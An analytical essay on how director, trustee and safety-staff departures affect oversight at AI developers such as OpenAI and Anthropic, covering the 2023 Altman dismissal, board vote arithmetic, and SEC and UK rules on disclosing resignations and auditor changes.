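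OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Unless a company's own rules differ, Delaware law lets a majority of the remaining directors fill an empty seat. If a class of shareholders elected the person who left, the other directors elected by that class can choose the successor. The default rules set no deadline for filling a seat, so directors who like the current balance can leave it empty, which may be easier than winning an argument over who should have it.

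### Three exits from OpenAI's board in 2023

At the start of 2023, the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI had nine directors. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for the company. The six outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Reid Hoffman; Shivon Zilis; and Will Hurd.

Hoffman, a venture capitalist, left in March because his investments in other AI companies could conflict with his duties. Zilis, an executive at Elon Musk's company Neuralink, left the same month, when Musk was setting up a rival to OpenAI. Hurd, a former Republican congressman, left in the summer to run for president. None of them blamed OpenAI's safety practices. The *New York Times* later reported that the remaining directors could not agree on replacements.

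When the board had nine members, removing Altman would have taken five votes, and the six outsiders could have supplied them without an insider. After three outsiders left, removal took four votes, so the remaining three needed one of the company's executives to join them. Sutskever did, and he, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo made exactly four. On the larger board, they would have needed a fifth vote from Hoffman, Zilis or Hurd, and nobody can say how those three would have voted.

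In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and had been waiting until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. Three routine departures from the board, none of them about safety, helped create that majority.

Toner has said that Altman tried to push her off the board in the autumn of 2023, after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. If she had left, Sutskever, McCauley and D'Angelo could still have removed him with three of the five remaining votes. But if an ally of Altman had then taken her seat, they would have needed four votes and been one short.

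### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that the board had dismissed him. 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in a Chinese business magazine that draws on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, describes the call and what followed. Altman and Brockman also lost their seats on the board. The board's public statement said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors and that this had made it harder for them to do their job, but it gave no examples.

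In May 2024, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner gave some reasons for the board's decision to fire Sam Altman. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, reported her claim that the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. She also said that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund and had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The last claim matters most for oversight because directors depend on managers for such information.

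The board gave way in less than a week. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. They may have felt loyal to him, but they also had a financial interest, because the crisis put in doubt a planned sale of employee shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was the first to sign, according to 中国企业家杂志, although she had told the board about problems with Altman's management. Sutskever signed too. In Hirschman's terms, the staff used the threat of exit to overturn a decision that the board had the formal authority to make.

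With Altman and Brockman gone, four directors remained and three made a majority. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo were still a majority after Sutskever changed sides, so they could legally have refused to take Altman back and appointed new directors. But they might soon have been governing a company with hardly any employees. Toner later said that a company lawyer had warned the directors that they could be breaching their duties if the company collapsed, and that she took this as an attempt to intimidate them. Robison (2023) covered the interview in which she first gave her side.

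Four days after the dismissal, the board agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a software executive, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. As concessions to the outgoing directors, Altman accepted an investigation into the events, and he and Brockman did not get their board seats back at once. But future directors who consider dismissing a chief executive will know that three of the four people who voted to dismiss Altman lost their board seats within a week, while he kept his job.

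### The review of the dismissal

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. They attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Altman rejoined the board that month along with three new directors.

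Taylor cited these findings when he answered Toner's account in May, and said he was disappointed that she kept returning to the subject. The findings contradict her less than his reply suggests, because she mostly complained that the directors could not rely on what Altman told them. A board in that position is less able to oversee safety, even if every product on the market is safe. The review was thorough by the standards of a private investigation, but OpenAI never published the full report, and the directors who commissioned it held their seats because of the settlement that brought Altman back.

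In the *Economist* that spring, Toner and McCauley wrote that AI companies' self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit, and that governments need to regulate. Their own case is good evidence for the first claim, because OpenAI's rules gave its directors full power over the chief executive and no duty to investors, and this was not enough. The case is weaker evidence that a board with more members, a clearer public explanation and a successor ready to take over would also have failed.

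Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces OpenAI's effort to restructure to Altman's removal and return. The first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business.

### OpenAI's structure since October 2025

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, to accept its restructuring plan, and they got it changed. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the shares when the restructuring closed, and Microsoft held roughly 27%. The Foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them.

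The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms OpenAI accepted. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. The company must sign a contract that gives the Safety and Security Committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. The committee can also order safeguards or stop a release even when the safety framework would allow the release. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar conditions.

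Both documents pay close attention to which board a director sits on and much less to what happens when one leaves.

| Condition | Effect when a director leaves |
|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints the company's directors | The Foundation can fill the seat, with no stated deadline |
| The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board | A new chair must meet the same condition |
| By October 2026, a second Foundation director must also stay off the company's board | No stated deadline for replacing that person later |
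| Most of the company's directors must be independent | Several exits could end the majority, with no stated time to restore it |
| California gets notice of material changes to the committee's authority | A change of members leaves its authority the same, so probably no notice |
| California gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, mission or Class N rights, or to moving a headquarters out of the state | No notice |
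| Delaware gets advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance | Unclear, and impossible if someone resigns without warning |

The California memorandum does not require anyone to tell the attorney general when a director leaves. The office could still find out quickly from the news, or by meeting members of a Foundation committee, who must be available twice a year, or senior company staff, who must be available every quarter. A duty to explain the departure would be more useful than a duty to report it. If Kolter, the committee's chair, were to resign because the company had withheld test results, the attorney general would learn from the news that he had left but might not learn why.

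### Who can outvote whom at OpenAI

The two boards have nearly the same members, which OpenAI says is meant to avoid fragmented governance. Summers left both in November 2025, after Congress released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. His departure was unrelated to AI, but it reduced the Foundation's board from nine members to eight. A majority still required five votes, so the share of directors who had to agree rose from 56% to 63%.

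Summers's seat stayed empty for about eight months. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced two new directors, without describing either as his successor. David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the financial company BNY joined both boards. Not For Private Gain objects that their companies are large enough customers for OpenAI to feature them on its website. A customer can criticize a supplier sharply, but is less likely to want a product delayed for the sake of people who don't buy it.

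Christiano's arrival in September brought the Foundation to 11 directors, assuming nobody else had left. All of them except Kolter and Christiano also sat on the company's board. Removing a company director would take six votes, so at least four would have to come from people judging a colleague on the company's board. If Kolter resigned and the Foundation did not replace him, removal would still take six votes from the remaining ten directors, and at least five would have to come from people on both boards.

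This overlap is why Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Foundation's control was "illusory". He said there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. That goes a little too far, since the old board had dismissed the chief executive, although the dismissal didn't last. But he was right that the Foundation's control is hard to believe in when the people who hold it would mostly be using it against themselves.

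### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created the committee in May 2024 with Taylor as chair and D'Angelo, Altman and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive, as members (OpenAI, 2024). Altman, as chief executive, was therefore helping to oversee his own decisions. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, joined in June. Altman's exit, which Morris (2024) reported in September, made the oversight more independent.

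Zico Kolter, who leads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair at the same time. He may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives everything its directors receive. These rights come with the position of chair, so a successor would inherit them, but the attorneys general's conditions would bar the successor from sitting on the company's board. Christiano is the only other director who now qualifies. If he took over, he would be the Foundation's only director who is not on the company's board, and the Foundation would have to find another.

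The best evidence that the committee does something comes from Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026, which Not For Private Gain quotes. He said that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, that its requests for more data had caused other delays, and that the company had not resisted. His testimony answers some of the doubts of Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the nonprofit Encode, who told Fortune (2025) that the commitments could matter a great deal or be just "words on paper". But Kolter did not say which models the committee had delayed or for how long. It is also not public whether anyone told the committee about the agents' message board before the Hugging Face break-in.

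Christiano's appointment changed the balance of votes on the committee more than at the Foundation. If the members from 2024 are still in place, the committee's five members are Kolter, Christiano, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. The last three also sit on the company's board. Before Christiano joined, Kolter needed the support of two of those three for a majority. With Christiano's support, he now needs only one. If either Kolter or Christiano left and nobody replaced him, the other would need two.

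An empty seat on the committee would also make ties possible. A two-two vote would block a release that needs the committee's approval, but allow one that goes ahead unless the committee stops it. OpenAI has not published the contract that creates the approval right or the 2024 resolution that defines the committee's authority, so outsiders cannot tell which rule applies. They also do not know what the company counts as a safety and security decision.

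### Christiano's two public roles

The OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano would sit on its board and the committee, and attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He can listen and ask questions at those meetings, but the company's directors can ignore him unless the committee or the Foundation uses its powers.

His appointment came about seven weeks before the deadline for the Foundation to have a second director who is not on the company's board, and it appears to satisfy Delaware's condition. California's condition is worded slightly differently, requiring a "current" Foundation director to serve only on the Foundation's board, and OpenAI has said that a second director would "transition" to that position. Read strictly, both could mean that someone already on the two boards would give up the company seat. Appointing a newcomer gives the Foundation an independent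 expert but leaves the overlap among existing directors unchanged. Neither attorney general appears to have objected.

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He also founded the research organisation that METR grew out of. Few people know more about alignment, but these connections make him less of an outsider than Summers was. He has partly offset this by being frank: he estimated the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and said that joining did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's safety practices. If he resigned and said the company had ignored the committee, people would find it hard to dismiss him as uninformed.

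He is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests advanced models. He will recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This is the right response to an obvious conflict, but it means OpenAI's committee has gained an expert whom the government can no longer fully use for its own oversight.

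### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

At Anthropic, the outside body is the Trust, whose main power is to elect directors. It does not run a committee or approve releases. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, describes the board on 7 October, a few weeks before the company listed on the stock market. The board had seven seats. Holders of common shares elected two directors, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Investors with preferred shares elected one, Yasmin Razavi. The Trust could elect four, but one of those seats was vacant. The other three belonged to Reed Hastings of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. The post does not list Jay Kreps, a software executive whom the Trust had elected in 2024, so the vacant seat may have been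 his.

The chief executive breaks any tie. The table shows what happens when the Trust's directors all vote together and all the other directors vote against them.

| Situation | Trust's directors | Other directors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seats filled | 4 | 3 | The Trust's directors win |
| One Trust seat empty | 3 | 3 | The chief executive decides |
| Two Trust seats empty | 2 | 3 | The other directors win |
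| One other seat empty | 4 | 2 | The Trust's directors win |

One vacancy is therefore enough to deprive the Trust's directors of their majority and give the deciding vote to the manager they are supposed to oversee. For example, they could not dismiss Dario Amodei against the wishes of the other three directors unless some rule stopped him from breaking the tie on his own dismissal. Press reports usually describe the Trust's power as if every seat were filled. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* correctly states that the Trust can appoint a majority of the board, but in early October the Trust had not done so.

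This calculation exaggerates the practical effect, because directors seldom vote in such clear blocs. The Trust does not instruct the people it elects, and Hastings might well agree with the founders on most questions. The Trust can also end the vacancy by electing someone. A careful search takes time, and a short vacancy may be better than a hasty choice. But no public rule limits how long a vacancy may last, and the balance of the board is different until it ends.

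The listing may have changed some of this. loops expected Anthropic to amend its founding document again just before the listing to give its founders special voting rights. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, wrote that the listing would put more pressure on the company's unusual structure. Some critics of the structure fear instead that founders' shares and the Trust together would leave ordinary shareholders with little influence, according to UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*.

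### Turnover among the trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors to one-year terms. Anthropic (2026) describes the trustees as independent of its managers and investors. Only one of the original five remains.

| Trustee | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah, global health executive | 2023 | Still serving in October 2026 |
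| Jason Matheny, head of the research institute RAND | 2023 | December 2023, to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 | April 2024, to join the US AI Safety Institute |
| Kanika Bahl, head of a development charity | 2023 | By October 2026 |
| Zach Robinson, head of an effective altruism organisation | 2023 | By October 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine, national security expert | June 2025 | Still serving in October 2026 |
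| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, former California judge | January 2026 | Apparently by October 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke, former chair of the Federal Reserve | July 2026 | Still serving in October 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs, Harvard physicist | October 2026 | Still serving in October 2026 |

The Trust was slow to replace the first people who left. The departures of Matheny and Christiano reduced it to three members, and it did not elect Fontaine until June 2025, 18 months after Matheny left. The Trust again had three members before Stubbs filled one of two vacancies in October 2026. If trustees decide by simple majority, two people could have chosen a director of one of the world's most valuable companies before he joined. With four trustees, a majority is three. The agreement that governs the Trust is not public, so the voting rule could be stricter.

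One-year terms make it easy to part with a trustee quietly. Nobody has to dismiss a person whose term is about to end, and outsiders can't tell whether a trustee who left wanted to go. Trustees, not managers, elect new members, which is a real protection. It would be stronger if the Trust published a short statement whenever a term ended, saying whether the trustee had sought another.

Trustees also cannot count on keeping their powers. Anthropic said in 2023 that a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, but it did not say how large. A trustee who expects to be overruled may avoid a confrontation, as may a director who remembers the events at OpenAI in November 2023.

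The turnover has changed the trustees' expertise. Christiano was a leading alignment researcher and Matheny had worked for years on AI policy. Their later colleagues know about central banking, national security, physics and global health. Stubbs has written about how AI models can make research harder to reproduce, but none of the four trustees serving in October 2026 had built a career on the safety of advanced AI. This may matter less at Anthropic than it would on OpenAI's committee, because choosing good directors takes judgement of people more than technical knowledge. But the Trust also advises Anthropic's leaders on major AI risks, and the lost expertise is harder to make up for in that role.

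### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of the shareholder votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority at Meta. If a director of either company resigned over AI safety, the remaining directors could fill the seat, but no successor could keep it for long without the controlling shareholders' support. Because these shareholders can replace the whole board, the number of directors on each side of a dispute matters much less than it does at OpenAI or Anthropic.

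Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which took over xAI in 2026, so the same is true of xAI. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, and its investors elect the directors every year. A director who resigned in protest could influence those investors, but they are mostly funds with a financial interest in the company's growth.

None of these four companies has a body like Anthropic's Trust or like OpenAI's committee, whose members must put safety ahead of shareholders. Directors at the four companies can and do ask about AI risks, but these companies have less formal safety oversight to lose when a director leaves.

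### Independence, continuity and expertise

A long-serving director learns which reports to distrust and which managers give honest answers, but after years of contact may find it uncomfortable to vote against those managers. Regular turnover reduces this discomfort, but the board loses the departing director's knowledge. That loss is probably more serious at AI developers than at most companies. A new director of a supermarket chain can visit the shops, while a new member of OpenAI's committee has to judge tests of an unreleased model that only the company's staff have seen.

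Research on ordinary companies supports this concern. In *When are outside directors effective?* (2010), the economists Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas studied American firms that new rules had forced to appoint more outside directors. The firms' performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the business, and worsened where information was hard to get. The study measured financial results, not safety, but independent overseers of AI developers should also need good information to be effective.

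The directors on OpenAI's old board were willing to act but, if Toner is right, did not have good information. Sutskever said in his deposition that the board was inexperienced and that the process had been rushed. More experienced directors might have prepared a fuller explanation for the staff and spoken to Microsoft first, but they might also have been less willing to dismiss a famous chief executive.

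Avoiding conflicts of interest can cause turnover. Hoffman left OpenAI's board because of possible conflicts, and Matheny and Christiano left Anthropic's Trust for similar reasons. These were proper decisions, but they removed people who understood AI well, and few experts have no ties to any developer. Christiano has held oversight roles at Anthropic, in the US government and at OpenAI within three years. A stricter rule against such moves would make overseers formally more independent, but they would probably understand less of what engineers tell them.

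A permanent staff working for the committee rather than the company would make this trade-off easier, because they could keep records of past tests, remember what managers had promised and brief new members in their first week. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the OpenAI Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. The Foundation had also not found an executive director by mid-2026, according to Inside Philanthropy. For now, the committee probably relies on the memories of a few part-time directors for much of what it has learned about OpenAI's models since 2024. If Kolter left, his successor would inherit his right to attend every meeting but not his knowledge of the two models that the committee had asked the company to delay.

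## What must a company disclose when a director, executive or accountant leaves?

While Anthropic was private, outsiders sometimes had to work out which of its directors had left from a list of those who remained. A company listed on a US stock exchange, however, must report certain departures to the SEC on Form 8-K, a public notice, usually within four business days. The SEC wrote these rules for investors, who mainly want to know who runs a company and who checks its accounts, so the rules don't cover most safety staff.

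### Directors and senior officers

Item 5.02 of Form 8-K sets a strict disclosure rule for when a director resigns, or refuses to stand again, because of a dispute about the company's "operations, policies or practices" that at least one executive officer knows about. The rule also applies when the company removes a director for cause. The company must give the date of the departure, name the board committees the director sat on and briefly describe the circumstances it believes led to the departure.

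If a director has written to the company about why she is leaving, the company must publish her letter with the notice. It must also show her its own account no later than the day it files the notice, and give her the chance to reply. It then has two business days to publish any reply. This gives a director a way to reach the public that an ordinary employee lacks, because the company must publish the reasons she sends it. She sends them only to the company, which already has any confidential information they contain.

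For other departures, the company need only report that the person has left and when. This weaker rule covers directors who leave without a disagreement. It also covers the chief executive, the president, the heads of finance, accounting and operations, and the "named executive officers", who are roughly the chief executive, the finance chief and the three other best-paid executive officers. If a chief operating officer with no board seat quit over safety, the company would not have to explain why. The lawyers Richman and Hermsen note that when a board appoints a director, the company must report it within four business days, even if the term starts later. Outsiders can therefore see how long a seat stayed empty.

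Hewlett-Packard, the computer maker, tried to avoid giving a reason when a director resigned in 2006. Its chair had ordered an inquiry into leaks from the board, and investigators had tricked telephone companies into handing over the records of directors and journalists. The director, Thomas Perkins, resigned in May over how the chair had handled the matter. The company reported his exit without a reason and did not publish his objections until September. It argued that he had quarrelled with the chair and not with the company, but the SEC rejected this in 2007. SEC staff now cite the case for the principle that the strict rule covers a dispute over a company's policy on leaks and over asking a director to resign because of them. The rule would very probably also cover a dispute over whether to release a dangerous model.

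Companies can still dispute when the four days begin. In a recent exchange with SEC staff over a 2024 resignation, one company argued that they began only once it had completed the necessary corporate steps, and the staff did not pursue the point. The larger weakness is that the strict rule depends on someone raising the disagreement. If a director thinks the safety tests are a sham but tells everyone she is leaving because she is too busy, the company has no disagreement to disclose.

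### Financial auditors

A company must disclose more history when its financial auditor leaves. Under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K, it must report that the auditor has resigned, declined to stand for reappointment or been dismissed. *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, a guide from the law firm Cooley, stresses that the four-day limit has no exceptions and that a company cannot wait until its annual report to disclose the change.

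Item 304 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's general rulebook on disclosure, sets out what the notice must contain:

- whether the auditor resigned, declined to stand again or lost the job through dismissal, and whether the board or its audit committee approved the change
- whether the auditor's reports for the past two years contained an adverse or qualified opinion
- any disagreement over accounting or the audit that was serious enough for the auditor to mention in its report if the company had not resolved it
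- any warning from the auditor of certain serious problems, such as that it could no longer trust what managers told it

The company must report the disagreements and warnings from the previous two financial years, and SEC staff have confirmed that it must also report those from the current year up to the day the auditor left. It must report a disagreement even if the two sides settled it or it had nothing to do with the departure.

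According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the company must then ask its former auditor for a letter telling the SEC whether the auditor agrees with the company's account of the departure. The company must publish the letter within ten business days of its notice, or within two days of receiving it if that is sooner.

The rule does not require a company to say why it changed auditors. An advisory committee to the US Treasury reported in 2008 that companies had given no reason for about 70% of the more than 1,300 auditor changes in 2006.

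In Britain, the Companies Act 2006 requires the departing auditor of a public interest company, mainly one with shares or bonds on a regulated UK market, a bank or an insurer, always to send the company a statement of its reasons for leaving. The company then has 14 days to send the statement to everyone entitled to its accounts or to ask a court to block its circulation, according to the text reproduced by Better Regulation. A court can block it if the auditor is using the statement to spread defamatory material needlessly. Unless the company goes to court, the auditor must also send the statement to the public register. According to the text in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Companies Act 2006*, the auditor must also send it at once to the audit authority, and failing to do so is an offence.

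The duty is weaker for private companies. A private company's auditor need not give reasons if it leaves at the end of its normal term. If it leaves mid-term, it must give its reasons unless all of them are on a short list of exempt reasons and it sees nothing that shareholders or creditors need to know. The exempt reasons include the winding-up of the company and some changes of auditor within a corporate group, according to *Auditor resignation*, guidance from ICAEW, the main accountancy body in England and Wales. Google DeepMind's main British company is private, so its auditor could leave at the end of a term without publicly explaining why.

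### People outside the rules

Item 5.02 usually doesn't cover a head of safety. It would cover one who was among the best-paid executive officers, but a safety leader who reports to a research executive, as Jain does at OpenAI, is unlikely to qualify. Even very senior scientists may not be covered. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, but Alphabet's 2025 proxy statement did not name him among the executives whose pay it had to disclose, so he could have left without the company having to file a notice under Item 5.02.

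Form 8-K does not cover every important event, according to WilmerHale's *Keeping Current with Form 8-K* (2023), so a company may also dissolve a safety team without filing a notice. A company would have to report an external evaluator's exit only if it had a material contract with the evaluator outside the ordinary course of business and ended it early. It would not have to report the exit if the contract expired on schedule.

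The rules also miss some of the most important overseers at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's trustees are not directors of the company, so Item 5.02 does not cover them. If the OpenAI company lists its shares, it will have to report the departure of any of its own directors, including those with no role in safety. It would not have to report it if Kolter or Christiano, who sit only on the foundation's board, resigned from the Safety and Security Committee in protest.

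| Who leaves | Notice required from a listed company? | What must it explain? |
|---|---|---|
| Director, over a disagreement | Yes | The disagreement, with any letter from the director |
| Director, for another reason | Yes | Nothing beyond the fact and date |
| Chief executive or another covered officer, if not also a director | Yes | Nothing beyond the fact and date |
| Financial auditor | Yes | Past disagreements and warnings, but not why it left |
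| Head of safety who is not a covered officer | No | Nothing |
| Members of a safety team | No | Nothing |
| External evaluator | Usually not | Usually nothing |
| Trustee of Anthropic's Trust, or a director only of OpenAI's foundation | No | Nothing |

### Which AI developers are listed?

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI is now the most prominent US developer not covered by the disclosure rules for listed companies.

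| Developer | Position in December 2026 | Whose exits the US rules cover |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Listed since November | Anthropic's directors, covered officers and auditor |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, which listed in June | SpaceX's |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, a listed company | Alphabet's |
| Meta and Microsoft | Listed | Their own |
| OpenAI | Private and preparing to list | Nobody's yet |

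The rules are less useful for xAI and Google DeepMind because their parent companies are large. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, calls xAI's parent, SpaceX, a "rocket-and-AI company". SpaceX's directors and best-paid executives may have much more to do with rockets and satellites than with testing xAI's models.

In June, OpenAI confidentially filed to go public. Altman said in September that the listing would wait until 2027 and called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). The company is aiming for the first half of that year, according to *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (Exame, 2026), a Brazilian report that draws on the *Financial Times*. It had not set a date by 5 December, according to the Turkish broadcaster NTV (*Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara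 yeni talimat*, 2026).

US rules let a company keep its draft prospectus confidential until 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. Until then, outsiders will not know what OpenAI has told the SEC about the safety leaders it lost in 2026. According to NTV, Brockman told staff in December that a listing would bring closer scrutiny of the company's business figures, and asked them to prioritize projects that earn money soon over expanding the user base. Investors will probably examine OpenAI's revenue much more closely than its turnover of safety staff.

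### What Anthropic told investors

According to Anthropic's public prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes as thezvi, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

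Anthropic has also planned for its founders' departure. Once most of them have gone and their special share has lapsed, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the terms ending at a time, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. The same article lists Narasimhan and Liddell as the members of the board's safety and risk committee. If either left after a dispute over safety, Anthropic would have to describe the dispute and state that he had sat on the committee, which it did not have to do before November.

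The filing is less specific about staff. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, counts 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages in SpaceX's. The risks include failing to keep key staff and, according to Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, damage to Dario Amodei's reputation. Most technology companies warn investors that they could lose important people. The warning protects a company from later complaints that it hid the risk, but investors can't learn from it how many safety researchers left last year.

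SEC rules don't require a company to report turnover for each team. A company must state how many people it employs and describe the measures it uses to manage its workforce, if these are material to the business. A company listing for the first time must also identify research scientists who are expected to contribute significantly to the business. It does not have to file a notice under Item 5.02 when one of them leaves, unless the scientist is also a director or covered officer.

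### The same resignation at two companies

Suppose a director on an AI developer's safety committee tells the chief executive on a Monday that she is resigning because the company released a model before staff had finished testing it. She also sends the company a letter with the details.

| Day | At a private developer | At a listed developer |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | She resigns | She resigns |
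| By Friday | The company need not announce anything | The company must publish the date, her committee seat, its account of the dispute and her letter |
| The next Monday | She may object in private | She writes that the company's account leaves out two failed tests |
| By that Wednesday | The company still need not announce anything | The company must publish her reply |

The private developer could thank her for her service and say she wanted to spend more time on other work, or it could remove her name from its website without announcing her departure. If she published the letter herself, she might breach her duty of confidentiality. At the listed developer, the public would have both her account and the company's within nine days.

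That difference shrinks if she is cautious, because the rule works best when a director is willing to quarrel in public. If she had told the listed company only that it was time to move on, and had not sent the letter, the notice could have been one sentence long. She might do this to protect her chances of joining another board, or because the company offered her a friendlier announcement in return.

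### What disclosed resignations reveal

Companies rarely report that a director left over a disagreement. Many voluntarily include a stock sentence denying any disagreement over the company's operations, policies or practices. This does not prove that the director was content, because a company can use the same sentence when a director had a complaint but decided not to raise it.

Directors who explain why they are leaving can make a dispute very clear to investors. In September 2024, all seven independent directors of 23andMe, a genetic testing company, resigned together. Their letter told chief executive Anne Wojcicki that they disagreed with her about the company's direction and that her voting power left them no good way to settle it. She held about 49% of the votes. Investors learned of the dispute at once, but the directors lost what influence they had, and the company filed for bankruptcy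 six months later. Anthropic's founders have slightly more of the ordinary vote than Wojcicki did, although they do not elect most of the board.

An auditor's exit can be equally informative. Ernst & Young resigned in October 2024 as auditor of Super Micro Computer, which makes servers for AI data centres, writing that it could no longer rely on what the managers and the audit committee told it. Super Micro published this in its notice six days later, and its shares fell by about a third that day. A special committee of the board later reported that it had found no evidence of fraud by managers. The company's next auditor approved its accounts but found weaknesses in its financial controls. Ernst & Young had a serious reason to leave, but investors who took its letter as proof of fraud inferred too much.

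Unexplained departures can also be informative. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, Angie Low and René Stulz (2017) found in *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?* that American companies performed worse after independent directors left unexpectedly, and were more likely to correct their published earnings and face shareholder lawsuits. Share prices fell on average when the departures became public.

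The study also tested whether losing the director caused the trouble. It compared these exits with directors' deaths, which also deprive a company of a director but do not depend on what the director expected. The evidence fitted better with directors foreseeing trouble and leaving before it arrived. If safety leaders behave the same way, an unexpected exit may be a useful warning even when the person says nothing. However, the study measured financial trouble, and a safety leader may leave for reasons that rarely affect a part-time director, such as an offer from a rival.

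### Should developers have to report the exit of a head of safety?

No AI law in California, New York or the European Union appears to require developers to disclose these departures. California's SB 53 comes fairly close for changes to organizational structure, because a large developer that materially changes its published safety framework must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. That rule could apply if the developer abolished a post described in the framework, but not if the person holding the post resigned.

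The EU's AI Act requires most non-EU developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and immediately tell the AI Office why. The rule is strong, but it covers a representative who deals with regulators and may never see a model being tested.

A duty to report only the fact of a departure would still be useful. Benton's exit from Anthropic went almost unnoticed at first, and it is unclear whether Agarwal still chaired the Safety Advisory Group when she left OpenAI. A notice giving the date, the person's responsibilities and the name of whoever took them over would answer such questions with little effort and let researchers count departures without relying on the press. An official notice would have added little in Heidecke's case, since journalists covered that exit within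 a day or so.

A duty to give the reason for a departure would probably produce stock phrases. Suppose 20 heads of safety leave over several years, five of them after a serious dispute about safety. If companies admit the dispute in one case and deny any disagreement in the other 19, four of those denials are misleading. The chance that a denial hides a dispute is then 21%, barely below the 25% a reader would have assumed without it. Now suppose the leavers can have a letter published, and three of the five do so. Two disputes remain hidden among the other 17 departures, so the chance of a hidden dispute falls to 12%. The absence of a letter is therefore more informative than a company's denial, provided that the leavers are free to write.

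British experience with auditors gives some reason to doubt that departure statements will be informative. ICAEW has published advice called *Driving more informative auditor resignation statements*, which suggests that these statements were not informative enough. A head of safety who owns shares in the company and hopes to work in the same small industry has stronger reasons to write something bland than an auditor, which is an independent firm with many clients.

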